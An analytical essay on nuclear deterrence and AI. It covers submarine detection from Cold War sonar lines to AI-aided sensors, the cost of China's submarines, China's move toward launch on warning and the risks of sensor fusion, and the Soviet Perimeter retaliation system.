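Cote's *The Third Battle* traces the American advantage to a line of underwater microphones that the US Navy laid off the Bahamas in 1951. By 1958 the Navy had lines along both coasts. Each had 40 microphones on 1,000 feet of cable, in a layer of the deep ocean that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. Analysts on shore sorted the sound by frequency, because propellers and turbines hum at steady pitches that stand out from the noise. In 1962 a line off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine crossing the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, several thousand kilometres away.

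Soviet boats from the northern bases had to pass through that gap because their early missiles could not reach American cities from the far side of the Atlantic. The microphones could locate a contact only roughly, and aircraft sent to find it sometimes chased merchant ships or marine life. But when the contact was a Soviet boat, an attack submarine (one built to hunt other vessels) could move in behind it, where the noise of the boat's propeller hid the pursuer. Some American crews followed a Soviet boat this way for a whole patrol.

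Most of the record of how well the US tracked Soviet missile submarines is still secret. Pimpale quotes the admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Americans were better at tracking than people usually acknowledge, but never good enough for a disarming strike. Both statements may be true. The Soviet Union had about 65 missile submarines in the 1980s and kept 80 to 90 per cent of them in port, which left only 7 to 13 to follow. The US could have known where all of those were and still been unable to sink them all before any could fire.

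### How long Moscow took to respond

The first remedy was a missile with a longer range. The Delta submarine, which entered service in 1973, carried missiles that could fly 3,500 to 4,500 miles, so it could threaten the United States from Arctic seas near its home ports without passing the microphones.

Moscow then turned those seas into bastions, home waters where a navy guards its missile submarines. Soviet exercises in 1975 had emphasised cutting Western sea lanes, but later ones concentrated on finding enemy submarines and protecting missile submarines.

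Quieter Soviet submarines came last. American officials had predicted them since the early 1960s and were embarrassed when Soviet boats stayed noisy. The Victor III attack submarine, deployed in 1978, was the first to surprise them with its quietness, and by the mid-1980s the Akula attack submarine was about as quiet as many American boats. Soviet missile submarines lagged behind the attack submarines in quietness.

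| Soviet response | First at sea | Years after the 1962 detection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-range missiles | 1973 | 11 | New missiles, and 42 modified submarines to carry them |
| Defended home waters | Mid to late 1970s | About 15 | Attack submarines, ships and aircraft tied to guard duty |
| Quiet attack submarines | 1978 to mid-1980s | 16 to more than 20 | Precision machine tools and strict quality control in the shipyards |

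Guarding the bastions was plainly expensive, though Cote gives no rouble figures. The US Navy set out to make it more expensive by sending attack submarines towards them. It hoped this would keep Soviet vessels on guard that would otherwise attack convoys.

The Soviet Union was slow to quiet its submarines largely because its shipyards belonged to powerful ministries that could resist the navy's demands for attention to detail, and because land-based missiles had priority for funding. Secret technology had little to do with the delay. A US Navy official told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the American methods, which involved attending to every pump, pipe and mounting. When the USS *Gurnard* left the shipyard surprisingly noisy, engineers found many small flaws in suppliers' parts but nothing wrong with the design.

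Moscow also seems not to have known how exposed it was. American crews followed up contacts only by listening, to avoid revealing what the microphones could do. Soviet leaders learned how vulnerable their missile boats were from a spy ring inside the US Navy, run by John Walker. The Americans tested their microphones on their own submarines, and so kept finding faults to repair. A state behind in sensors may therefore lose years before it begins to respond.

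### What can give a submarine away

Sound is still the main danger, but submarines have become quieter while shipping has made the oceans louder. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software can only partly make up for this. A program sensitive enough to detect a very faint submarine will also classify some noise as submarines, and a search involves thousands or millions of such classifications every hour. At a million an hour, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would still give the navy 240 false alarms a day to investigate.

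AI can lower that error rate by learning what ordinary ocean noise sounds like. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that this is the only proposed use of new technology that really improves detection, though gradually. Longer microphone lines and longer listening times also help, but the ocean distorts sound as it travels, which limits both.

A submarine can also move into water that the searcher has already checked, so one complete sweep of an area may miss it, though it would be enough to find a stationary object. In the standard formula for random search, the chance of having found the submarine is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the number of times the searcher has covered the area. Covering it once gives a 63 per cent chance, and covering it three times gives 95 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of finding all the boats in a group of five, the searcher must cover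 the area about 4.6 times and keep track of the boats it has found while it looks for the rest.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the best low-frequency systems at about 50 to 100 kilometres. AI could help separate a submarine's echo from echoes off the seabed. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to leave. Hull coatings also absorb some of the sound.

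A steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the signal falls with the cube of distance, as at the MX shelters. Ordinary detectors work at a few hundred metres. Pimpale cites a superconducting detector, developed in China in 2017, with a range of 6 kilometres. Going from 300 metres to 6 kilometres means measuring a field 8,000 times weaker. Software can filter out noise from waves and geology, but it cannot stop the signal from weakening with distance. An aircraft flying at 500 km/h with a 6-kilometre detector would search 6,000 square kilometres an hour, and 140 of them could cover 20 million square kilometres in a day. A rich country could do this with cheap drones if the detector works at full range from a moving aircraft over a real sea. Stefanick thinks magnetic fields are detectable only locally.

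A submarine about 170 metres long also leaves a wake, which in some conditions alters the surface enough for a radar satellite to detect it. AI might help most with this kind of detection, by improving models of the ocean. The effect is strongest when the submarine is shallow or fast. Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably find missile submarines that stay deep and slow in the open ocean, and Pimpale concedes that radar cannot detect a wake under ice.

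Lasers can detect a submarine at any speed. Certain colours of light pass through seawater, so a satellite can shine a laser into the ocean and locate a hull from the reflection. Pimpale gives a limit of about 200 metres' depth, with a 500-metre system under development in China. Clouds and ice block the light completely. An attacker can wait for clear weather, but it needs clear skies over every patrol area at once, and AI can only help predict when that will happen.

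Underwater drones could carry microphones or magnetic detectors close to a submarine and then follow it. They currently navigate poorly without human help, but AI could fix that. Power is a harder problem, because batteries run down, diesel engines are noisy, and a small drone's sensors sit close to its motor. Pimpale suggests using small nuclear reactors, which might take a year or more to develop. Drones also have difficulty sending back information without being detected.

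### Twenty safe years or a four-year race

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond". One reason is that every step of the search for a submarine is uncertain, and the defender can add to that uncertainty at will. The other is that the sensors, drones and software that might find a distant enemy's submarines are easier to install, maintain and protect near a country's own coast, where they guard its own submarines. He expects both sides' technology to improve in parallel, so the defender should benefit first. Sanchez, who also looked at quantum sensors and satellites, thinks a serious threat is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

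Pimpale accepts much of this for countries that advance together, but asks what happens if one of them gains a large lead in AI. Much of the work of building a surveillance system is software for filtering signals, combining sensors and steering drones. He estimates that a country with a big enough lead could build the system in two to four years, with dense constellations of radar and laser satellites and large fleets of drones. A new submarine would take five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design, so the old submarines would be exposed in the meantime.

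This is a serious argument, because Stefanick's twenty years rest on an assumption about the pace of research that AI could upset. But a new submarine is the slowest of the defender's options. The Soviet Union got more protection, sooner, from a new missile and a change of patrol area. A defender can also send more boats to sea, move them under ice or buy decoys, and none of that takes five years. Pimpale's own survey makes the attacker's side look harder as well. He finds no single decisive sensor, expects that several would have to work together, and is least sure that AI can help with manufacturing them in quantity. (He also hopes for a compact detector of neutrinos, particles that reactors emit and nothing can shield, but does not know whether one is physically possible.)

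The Soviet case does support Pimpale on one point. An attacker needs to be able to find submarines only until the defender notices the danger, and Moscow failed to notice for years. Pimpale suggests hiding the new sensors by adding radar to communications satellites such as Starlink. The attacker would not need a submarine's precise position, because by his figures a one-megaton depth charge destroys a submarine within 2.25 miles. If the submarine was moving at 5 knots, about seven charges would cover everywhere it could have reached in the hour since it was last detected. At 20 knots it would take more than 100, but a crew that does not know it has been found has no reason to go that fast, and doing so is noisy.

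Pimpale's case is strongest against boats in shallow home waters, so the countries that rely on bastions should worry first. It is weakest against American boats, which have tens of millions of square kilometres of deep ocean to use.

### Decoys and guards

Winter-Levy described the cheapest protection, which is to play recorded submarine sounds through an underwater loudspeaker. Like a dummy launcher, the decoy would have to behave convincingly. The loudspeaker would have to travel on a drone and vary its sounds, because one that never moved or repeated the same ten minutes of noise would not fool good software for long.

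The defender can also plant microphones on the seabed in a bastion to listen for intruders. Soviet crews led their missile boats past friendly sensors to expose anything following them, a practice they called delousing, which should work on drones too. Mines, coastal radar and air defences make the area dangerous for ships and aircraft, and the United States has fewer attack submarines to risk there. It had 50 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

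Seabed sensors cost much less than the ships and aircraft that respond to them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Tides of Change* (2018) predicts that protecting missile submarines will become an important reason for China's conventional military buildup. Neighbours may see the added ships as an attempt to dominate the South China Sea and build up their own forces in turn. Stefanick thinks China and Russia will turn to drones and sensors partly to free their fleets from protecting submarines.

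### China's six boats

China has six Type 094 missile submarines, each with 12 launch tubes, at a base on the southern island of Hainan. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first of them were about 100 times as loud as the quietest American and Russian boats. If sound spread evenly in all directions, a listener could hear such a boat from ten times as far away. The later ones are probably quieter. Some Chinese sources have compared the noise of even the early version to that of the Los Angeles class, an older American attack submarine, though in 2009 US naval intelligence rated it noisier than Russia's Akula. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese boats were too quiet for the US Navy to be sure of finding them in a crisis. He had worried about China's navy throughout his career and may have wanted Congress to share his concern,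 but his statement is notable because these are the noisiest missile submarines of the three powers.

The range of their missiles limits where China's submarines can hide. The new JL-3 flies about 10,000 kilometres. It cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. From the Bohai Sea, a gulf close to Beijing, it can reach the northwest, but a boat would have to sail out past northeastern Japan to threaten Washington, D.C. China can defend the Bohai better than almost any other water, but it is very shallow. A submarine there could not dive below the 200 metres that Pimpale says lasers can reach, and its wake would be close to the surface. Muddy water would shorten the lasers' reach, but new sensors would still work best in the bastion that best suits the missile. A few thousand kilometres more missile range would help these boats more than further quieting.

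On 6 July 2026 China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, more than 7,200 kilometres away. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was the older JL-2, flying its full range for the first time. The Pentagon thinks the JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on China's submarines. The test showed that a crew can launch a long-range missile from underwater, but it is weak evidence about the JL-3.

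The next class, the Type 096, should be larger and quieter. Some experts think it could match Russia's newest Borei class, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Russia was helping with the propulsion. China was due to begin building it in the early 2020s, but in 2024 the Pentagon still expected construction to start "soon". Meanwhile, the shipyard is building more Type 094s. With both classes in service, China might have eight to ten boats.

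Quieting a submarine does not protect it in port. Since 2021 China has usually kept one missile submarine at sea, with some gaps. Satellite pictures from 8 March 2026 showed its whole fleet of six, four at Hainan and two at the shipyard, so an attacker that day would not have had to search the ocean. The Hainan base has a tunnel into a mountain, but an attacker could block the entrance.

### What a submarine costs

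Missile submarines are an expensive and slow countermeasure. An American Columbia-class submarine costs roughly $10 billion. China doesn't publish a price for its boats, but they are smaller and surely cheaper. China dug most of its 320 desert silos in less time than an American shipyard needs to build one submarine.

Submarines compare better with silos when the measure is how many missiles survive an attack. If one Chinese boat in six is at sea and nobody finds it, each boat in the fleet contributes two surviving missiles on average. A silo targeted by two accurate warheads has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, so it would take 200 silos to match one submarine. Even at the American price, the submarine is the better buy if a silo and its missile cost more than $50 million. Putting the MX into existing silos would have cost $146 million a missile in the 1980s.

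Mobile launchers are a much stronger alternative to submarines. If China kept one launcher in six on the move and half of those escaped, a submarine would be worth only 24 launchers. At $10 billion, it would be the better buy only if each truck and missile cost more than $400 million, which is hard to believe. This comparison also leaves out the cost of the submarine's escorts, and an enemy that found the submarine could destroy 12 missiles at once.

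Submarines are therefore expensive insurance against a failure that would expose the trucks. It may well be worth having some, since a satellite radar that finds every launcher on land will not find a boat in deep water. The cheap way to improve the submarine force is to keep its boats at sea more of the time. Keeping two boats out instead of one would double the number of surviving missiles without building anything, though it would take more crews and maintenance.

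### Who can fire

More patrols would also require Chinese leaders to trust their navy. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the boats on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed it, and it would break with China's habit of keeping warheads in storage. A submarine is harder to reach by radio than a silo. China is presumably working on ways to get orders through reliably and to stop a crew from firing without them. In case communications fail, a government can leave more authority with the captain, as Britain does with its sealed letters, without giving a machine the decision to launch.

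Machines may gain the authority to attack in the waters around missile submarines. Naval mines already explode without human approval. If China or Russia arms the drones that guard its bastions, those drones will often be out of contact when they meet an intruder, and will have to attack without approval or let it pass. Allowing them to attack would delegate the use of conventional weapons, not nuclear ones, but the intruder might be an American submarine with more than a hundred people on board.

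## China's move toward launching on warning

China's 320 desert silos can't survive by hiding, as missile trucks and submarines do, and almost none of their missiles survive an American attack in the CSIS simulation. China could still use those missiles if it fired them before the American warheads landed. Its military writers call this "early warning counterstrike", which is much the same as launch on warning.

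### From detection to launch

Infrared satellites can detect a rising missile's hot exhaust against the cold Earth. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, summarised by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. Once the engines burn out, ground radars have to find the warheads. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) cites Chinese reports that the country's large radars have a range of about 4,000 kilometres.

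People do the rest. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) divides the American process into assessing the situation, comparing possible responses and sending orders to the forces. Officers have to judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. The leader then chooses a response, which can be to wait.

China has not published how long its crews need to launch, but some American figures are public. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that US forces on alert could carry out a prepared option in "only a few minutes". A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's (2019) collection of declassified documents estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

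The table combines these figures. It assumes that a missile fired from the United States takes 30 minutes to arrive, that a submarine's warhead takes 14 minutes (the figure Li used), and that Chinese crews work as fast as American ones.

| Minutes after the American launch | Missile from the United States | Missile from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
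| Last moment to order a launch | 23 | 7 |
| Warheads land | 30 | 14 |
| *Time left to assess and decide* | *About 19* | *About 3* |

The three minutes in the last column have to cover finding the leader, explaining the situation and getting an answer. Hans Kristensen has likewise estimated that a Chinese system would allow only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

A leader who waited for radar to confirm an attack would lose most of the 19 minutes. A warhead travelling at seven kilometres a second covers 4,000 kilometres in just under ten minutes, so a radar near the target would pick it up about 20 minutes into its flight. The leader would then have about three minutes left. Radars placed further forward would help, but waiting for a second sensor would still use up scarce time.

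### Speed in place of concrete

Chinese silos protect missiles poorly against accurate warheads, but they are good places to launch solid-fuel missiles from because cables can connect a fixed position to headquarters. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of 100 loaded silos, one missile would survive on average. If China launched half of the 100 missiles before the warheads landed, it could retaliate with 50. CSIS sees little value in the silos for retaliation unless China adopts a mature launch-on-warning posture and a sturdier warning system.

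Launch on warning is also cheap, as the Office of Technology Assessment found when it compared ways to base the MX missile. A few satellites and radars surely cost less than rebuilding 320 silos to be several times stronger.

But launching on warning is a more fragile kind of protection than a strong silo, which still protects its missile after the enemy has cut the communication lines. A missile that relies on warning is lost if the satellites fail, nobody can reach the leader, or the leader hesitates. Gorgoń points out that with only three warning satellites, losing one could blind the whole system, which makes the satellites a tempting first target.

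Some attacks would also give little or no warning. Cruise missiles and stealth bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, which makes them harder for infrared satellites to detect. Richter and Tom (2026) conclude in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down, rather than to trigger a nuclear launch. Infrared satellites also would not have seen the drones that Ukraine smuggled to Russian airfields.

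### What China has built

In 2019 the Pentagon described launch on warning as something China aspired to, and in 2023 as a system China was putting into practice. Its 2025 report, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, says more cautiously that China "probably made progress" in 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon expects China to keep refining the capability and training for it through the rest of the decade.

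China's early-warning satellites belong to a programme called Huoyan, or "fire eyes", though it describes them as communications test satellites. The Pentagon counted at least one in 2019 and at least three by 2022. China probably launched two more in 2024 and early 2025, according to Pentagon findings collected by the Heritage Foundation, but CSIS still counts three. China has also been building large warning radars since 2009.

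Gorgoń reports that *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) counts at least seven of these radars at six sites. Logan and Saunders find that China now has everything it needs for a rudimentary version of launch on warning: the sensors, some missiles that crews can fire at short notice, and a command structure that can process warnings and pass on orders. They do not think China's military has adopted the posture yet.

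The Pentagon says that more than 100 of the desert silos now hold missiles, and it thinks those missiles are very likely there so that China can launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a year earlier the Pentagon had said only that China had loaded some of the silos.

China has practised parts of a launch on warning. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China can launch many silo missiles rapidly. In another exercise, a brigade fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the simulated warheads arrived, though it had just finished its preparations when the warning came. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, claimed that units had cut their reaction times "from days and hours to minutes".

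The Rocket Force now keeps part of its arsenal on continuous alert, and since late 2022 its newspaper has used the slogan "duty is battle". The slogan is weak evidence of what crews can do, but it suggests what their commanders want from them.

The best evidence that China has not finished moving to launch on warning is where it keeps its warheads. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China had only about 24 warheads mounted on missiles. If that was right, most of the missiles in the loaded silos had no warheads. The number may have risen since, and Cheng thinks China is likely adopting the posture. China has probably built a system that it could use in a crisis, after moving warheads to the silos, but that it does not yet rely on in normal times.

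### A promise never to strike first

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its military specialists argue that launch on warning keeps this promise because the enemy has already struck first. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the military's main academy, says that China may launch once it has truly established that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way, before any have exploded. Engineers at the Rocket Force's university define early warning counterstrike in the same way.

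Fu Cong, who then headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, disagreed. In 2019 he said that launching on warning would break the promise and called on every nuclear power to give up the practice.

The textbook's argument is reasonable as long as the warning is correct. If the warning is false, China will have started a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its promise. Whether China keeps the promise therefore depends on the accuracy of its sensors and of the people reading them.

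Even a correct warning may not show what kind of attack is coming. A Chinese commentator wrote in the *Global Times* in 2022 that once a Tomahawk cruise missile is in the air, it is practically impossible to tell whether its warhead is nuclear. Ballistic missiles pose the same problem, because infrared satellites detect the exhaust and not the warhead. The problem may become more serious as the United States puts more launchers for conventional missiles in the Pacific.

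Some Chinese specialists worry about false alarms. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom take this as an indirect criticism of China's own plans.

The 2020 edition of the textbook no longer mentions early warning counterstrike, but it calls for keeping the missile force on fairly high alert even in peacetime. Cheng infers that China wants to be able to fire before the enemy's warheads explode without committing itself to doing so. Keeping the choice open would be much safer than a fixed rule to launch on warning, provided Chinese leaders expect enough of their weapons to survive if they wait.

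### Fears of American AI

Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in an article published on 23 November 2026, which *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises. Chinese researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could shorten US nuclear decision-making, which now takes 15 to 30 minutes, to 90 seconds or less.

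They were writing about how quickly Washington might decide, which would matter most for mobile launchers, since these can drive away while an attacker deliberates. By Li's formula, destroying a launcher that moves at 20 km/h takes about 9 to 20 warheads if the last sighting is 15 to 30 minutes old when the attacker fires, and about three if it is 90 seconds old.

A president seems unlikely to choose nuclear war within 90 seconds of someone spotting a truck. A government planning a disarming strike could make the political decision days in advance and leave only the aiming until the last moment. AI could help a great deal with that. The speed of the president's decision would then hardly matter, but the warhead would still take 14 minutes to arrive.

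A faster American decision would also not shorten any of the times in the table above, which start when the missiles leave the ground. China might lose some earlier warning, because it would have less time to notice American preparations. An attack on its command network would be worse, because China might then have working sensors and loaded missiles but no dependable way to send an order. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese specialists that an AI system interfering with such a network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

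The review is good evidence that Chinese researchers fear American AI, but much weaker evidence of what that AI can do. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, notes that the review does not show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and contains no official statement from Beijing. Still, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing's calculations. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

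Chinese experts have overrated American military AI before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 58 journal articles by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics, published between 2016 and 2020. These experts tended to credit the United States with more capability than public reporting supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and plans. CSET compares this to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The articles are old by the standards of AI, and the United States may since have gained the capabilities they exaggerated. But even a mistaken fear can influence what China builds. Li made a similar point about American claims to be able to track every launcher.

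China began moving toward launch on warning too early for fear of AI to explain it. It was building the radars by 2009 and describing the concept in its textbook by 2013, well before most of the studies in either review. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts have long worried that precise conventional weapons could threaten the country's nuclear forces. AI makes that worry more acute and may give China a reason to move faster. *The New York Times* suggests AI could also make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

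China is also working on military AI. Some of the studies in the review examine how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past enemy defences. If this works, China would need fewer surviving missiles to retaliate. The AI would help a missile reach its target after people had decided to fire it. This year, two Chinese military institutes also published an analysis of the danger that AI will amplify false data.

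### Merging the sensors

The American military requires two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack before it retaliates. China has both kinds, but Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't require confirmation from both. They admit outsiders can't know this with much confidence.

Their evidence comes from what Chinese specialists write about and what the military rewards. An analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, published in 2018, found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about systems missing something real, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, the director of a Rocket Force research office earned praise for removing security measures that slowed down command. Several Chinese teams have used machine learning to combine data from many sensors and judge whether an object is a ballistic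 missile. Some analysts hope this will reduce false alarms and give leaders more time.

They may be right. Merged data can correct for noise in one sensor and keep the system working if another fails. But merging can also remove the protection that comes from having two independent sources. Suppose the satellites and the radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. A country that acted on either would face a false alarm about every 16 months, while one that waited for both to report an attack on the same day would face one about every 2,700 years. A program that simply adds up the evidence may lose much of this benefit, because a strong enough false signal from the satellites could outweigh the lack of any signal from the radars. An officer who sees only the program's conclusion would not know that the sensors disagreed.

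That kind of disagreement mattered on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes such false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

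Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* overstates its case in arguing that an AI in Petrov's position would almost certainly have launched. A program that required radar confirmation would have waited, as he did. But its designers would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and they would have been under pressure to leave it out if waiting for the radar took up most of the time available. Petrov's other reason for doubt, that five missiles made no sense as an opening attack, came from his general understanding of war. A current AI model might well reason the same way, although nobody could test it on a real attack first. Petrov also had no authority to launch. His job was to report what he believed to his superiors, who could have overruled him.

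People don't always doubt a machine's output. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to stop a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) specifies that the analyst used a large language model. Officers presumably had more time to find the mistake than a missile warning would have given them, but they had begun planning to use force before they found it.

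### Whether automated launch would follow

Launch on warning creates a demand for automated analysis. With three minutes to assess an attack, people cannot compare raw data from several satellites and radars by hand, and the Chinese engineering papers show that the military is looking for software to do it. According to Noude, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told *The New York Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether to launch. Automation bias, which Horowitz and colleagues describe, is therefore a serious risk.

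There is no comparable evidence that China plans to let software order a launch. Richter and Tom judge automated retaliation unlikely. In 2021 an expert in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued against it, citing the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and another false alarm from 1980. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The *PLA Daily* has promised for years that AI cannot replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise can be kept.

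Cheng expects Xi's distrust of his officers to make him reluctant to let them launch without a fresh order from him. But the same distrust might lead him to prefer a machine, which can't conspire against him. He would still have to trust the people who built and maintained it, and the faulty silo lids give him little reason to.

The strongest reason for China to automate the launch would be a belief that its leader could not decide in time and that none of its nuclear forces would survive if he didn't. More missile trucks on the road or another submarine at sea would weaken the second belief. Chambers and colleagues make the same argument about the United States. They want it to keep the option of launching promptly while prioritizing more survivable forces and command links, so that a president feels less pressure to use them before they are destroyed. Even the small number of mobile launchers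 that survive in the CSIS simulation would give a Chinese leader some reason to wait and find out whether the warning was real.

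## Automated retaliation in the Soviet Union and Russia

As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating a nuclear launch. Its engineers devised a system called Perimeter in the 1970s and tested it in 1984, and Russia still operates it. Perimeter can order the surviving missiles to fire after an attack has killed the country's leaders. It is the closest historical example of a government automating part of its launch process because it feared a first strike.

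### The fear of losing the leadership

Soviet planners feared decapitation, an attack on the few people who could order retaliation. American missiles fired from submarines could destroy Moscow in about 13 minutes, according to Slate. More silos, mobile launchers or submarines would not have solved this problem, because the country could not retaliate if nobody was left to order the surviving weapons to be fired.

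The United States was just as exposed. Blair (2014), a former Minuteman launch officer, describes declassified studies that all found a small number of Soviet warheads could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents responded by giving senior commanders conditional authority to launch. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) dates these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. They applied if a commander lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

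Soviet leaders were more reluctant to share the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Blair, in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, calls tight central control a core value of Russian political and military culture. Soviet leaders wanted to ensure that their country could retaliate after their deaths, without giving anyone else the power to launch in normal times.

### How Perimeter works

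Blair's account and one by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build the system, fit together fairly well. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises the second. The sequence is roughly this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends part of the missiles' unlocking code to a radio station near Moscow. Without it, the station cannot order a launch.
2. Sensors look for the tremors, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
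3. If they detect an attack, the system tries to contact the political and military leaders.
4. If nobody answers, a small crew in a bunker can set off the retaliation.
5. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters, take off from protected silos or mobile launchers. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to fire.
6. The missiles that receive the order launch without any action by their own crews.

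Command rockets relay the launch order because a nuclear attack would probably wreck cables and antennas on the ground. On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the whole chain. The radio station sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of the missiles launched towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test.

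### What the crew in the bunker decides

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. Blair spoke to Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but not impossible. It has gained support since, and the command missiles are now well attested. In a 1995 interview published much later, Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said they were well hidden near the silo fields (Rijmenants 2010).

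Accounts differ over how much the crew decides. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* is the best-known history of the system, gives the officers a larger role. As quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, he describes higher authority giving permission in advance and duty officers hurrying to hardened concrete globes deep underground. A similar account on Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four officers with a checklist. They may launch if the switch is on, the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are dead, and there is evidence of nuclear strikes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising another journalist's article, mentions only one man.

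Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks much of the confusion comes from the name. Sovietologist's *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009) reports his view that "Dead Hand" was a mid-1980s proposal for a fully automatic system, which the Soviet Union rejected. Perimeter only passes launch authority to people in a hardened command centre. However, Kataev used "Dead Hand" for one of two triggers for the command missiles, so even insiders did not use the name consistently.

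Podvig and Hoffman are probably right that people have to decide whether to launch. Even in Blair's account, the system can't launch until the general staff activates it and a crew does its part. But the crew's judgement may make little difference. Stanislav Petrov could weigh a satellite warning against the lack of confirmation from ground radars and his own sense of how a war would start, whereas an officer in the bunker would have three yes-or-no questions to answer, no superior to ask, and strong reason to believe that Moscow had been destroyed.

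Perimeter also removed the need for missile crews further down the chain of command, some of whom might hesitate or refuse to launch. Its command rockets bypass them, even on mobile launchers. The system therefore moved the launch decision from senior people to junior ones and automated most of its execution.

### Why the Soviet Union kept the crew

Hoffman told ABC News that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. The reasons are partly guesswork because records of the debate are still secret. A government so attached to central control had an obvious reason to distrust a machine that nobody could overrule. It also had little to gain, because with a crew already in a deep bunker, full automation would help only if the crew died or refused to act.

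An always-on automatic system would also have had far more opportunities to make a mistake. If leaders switch Perimeter on for one week in ten years, a false signal from its sensors can matter for only about one five-hundredth of the time. That fraction overstates the protection, because leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, when false signals are most dangerous, but the difference is still large.

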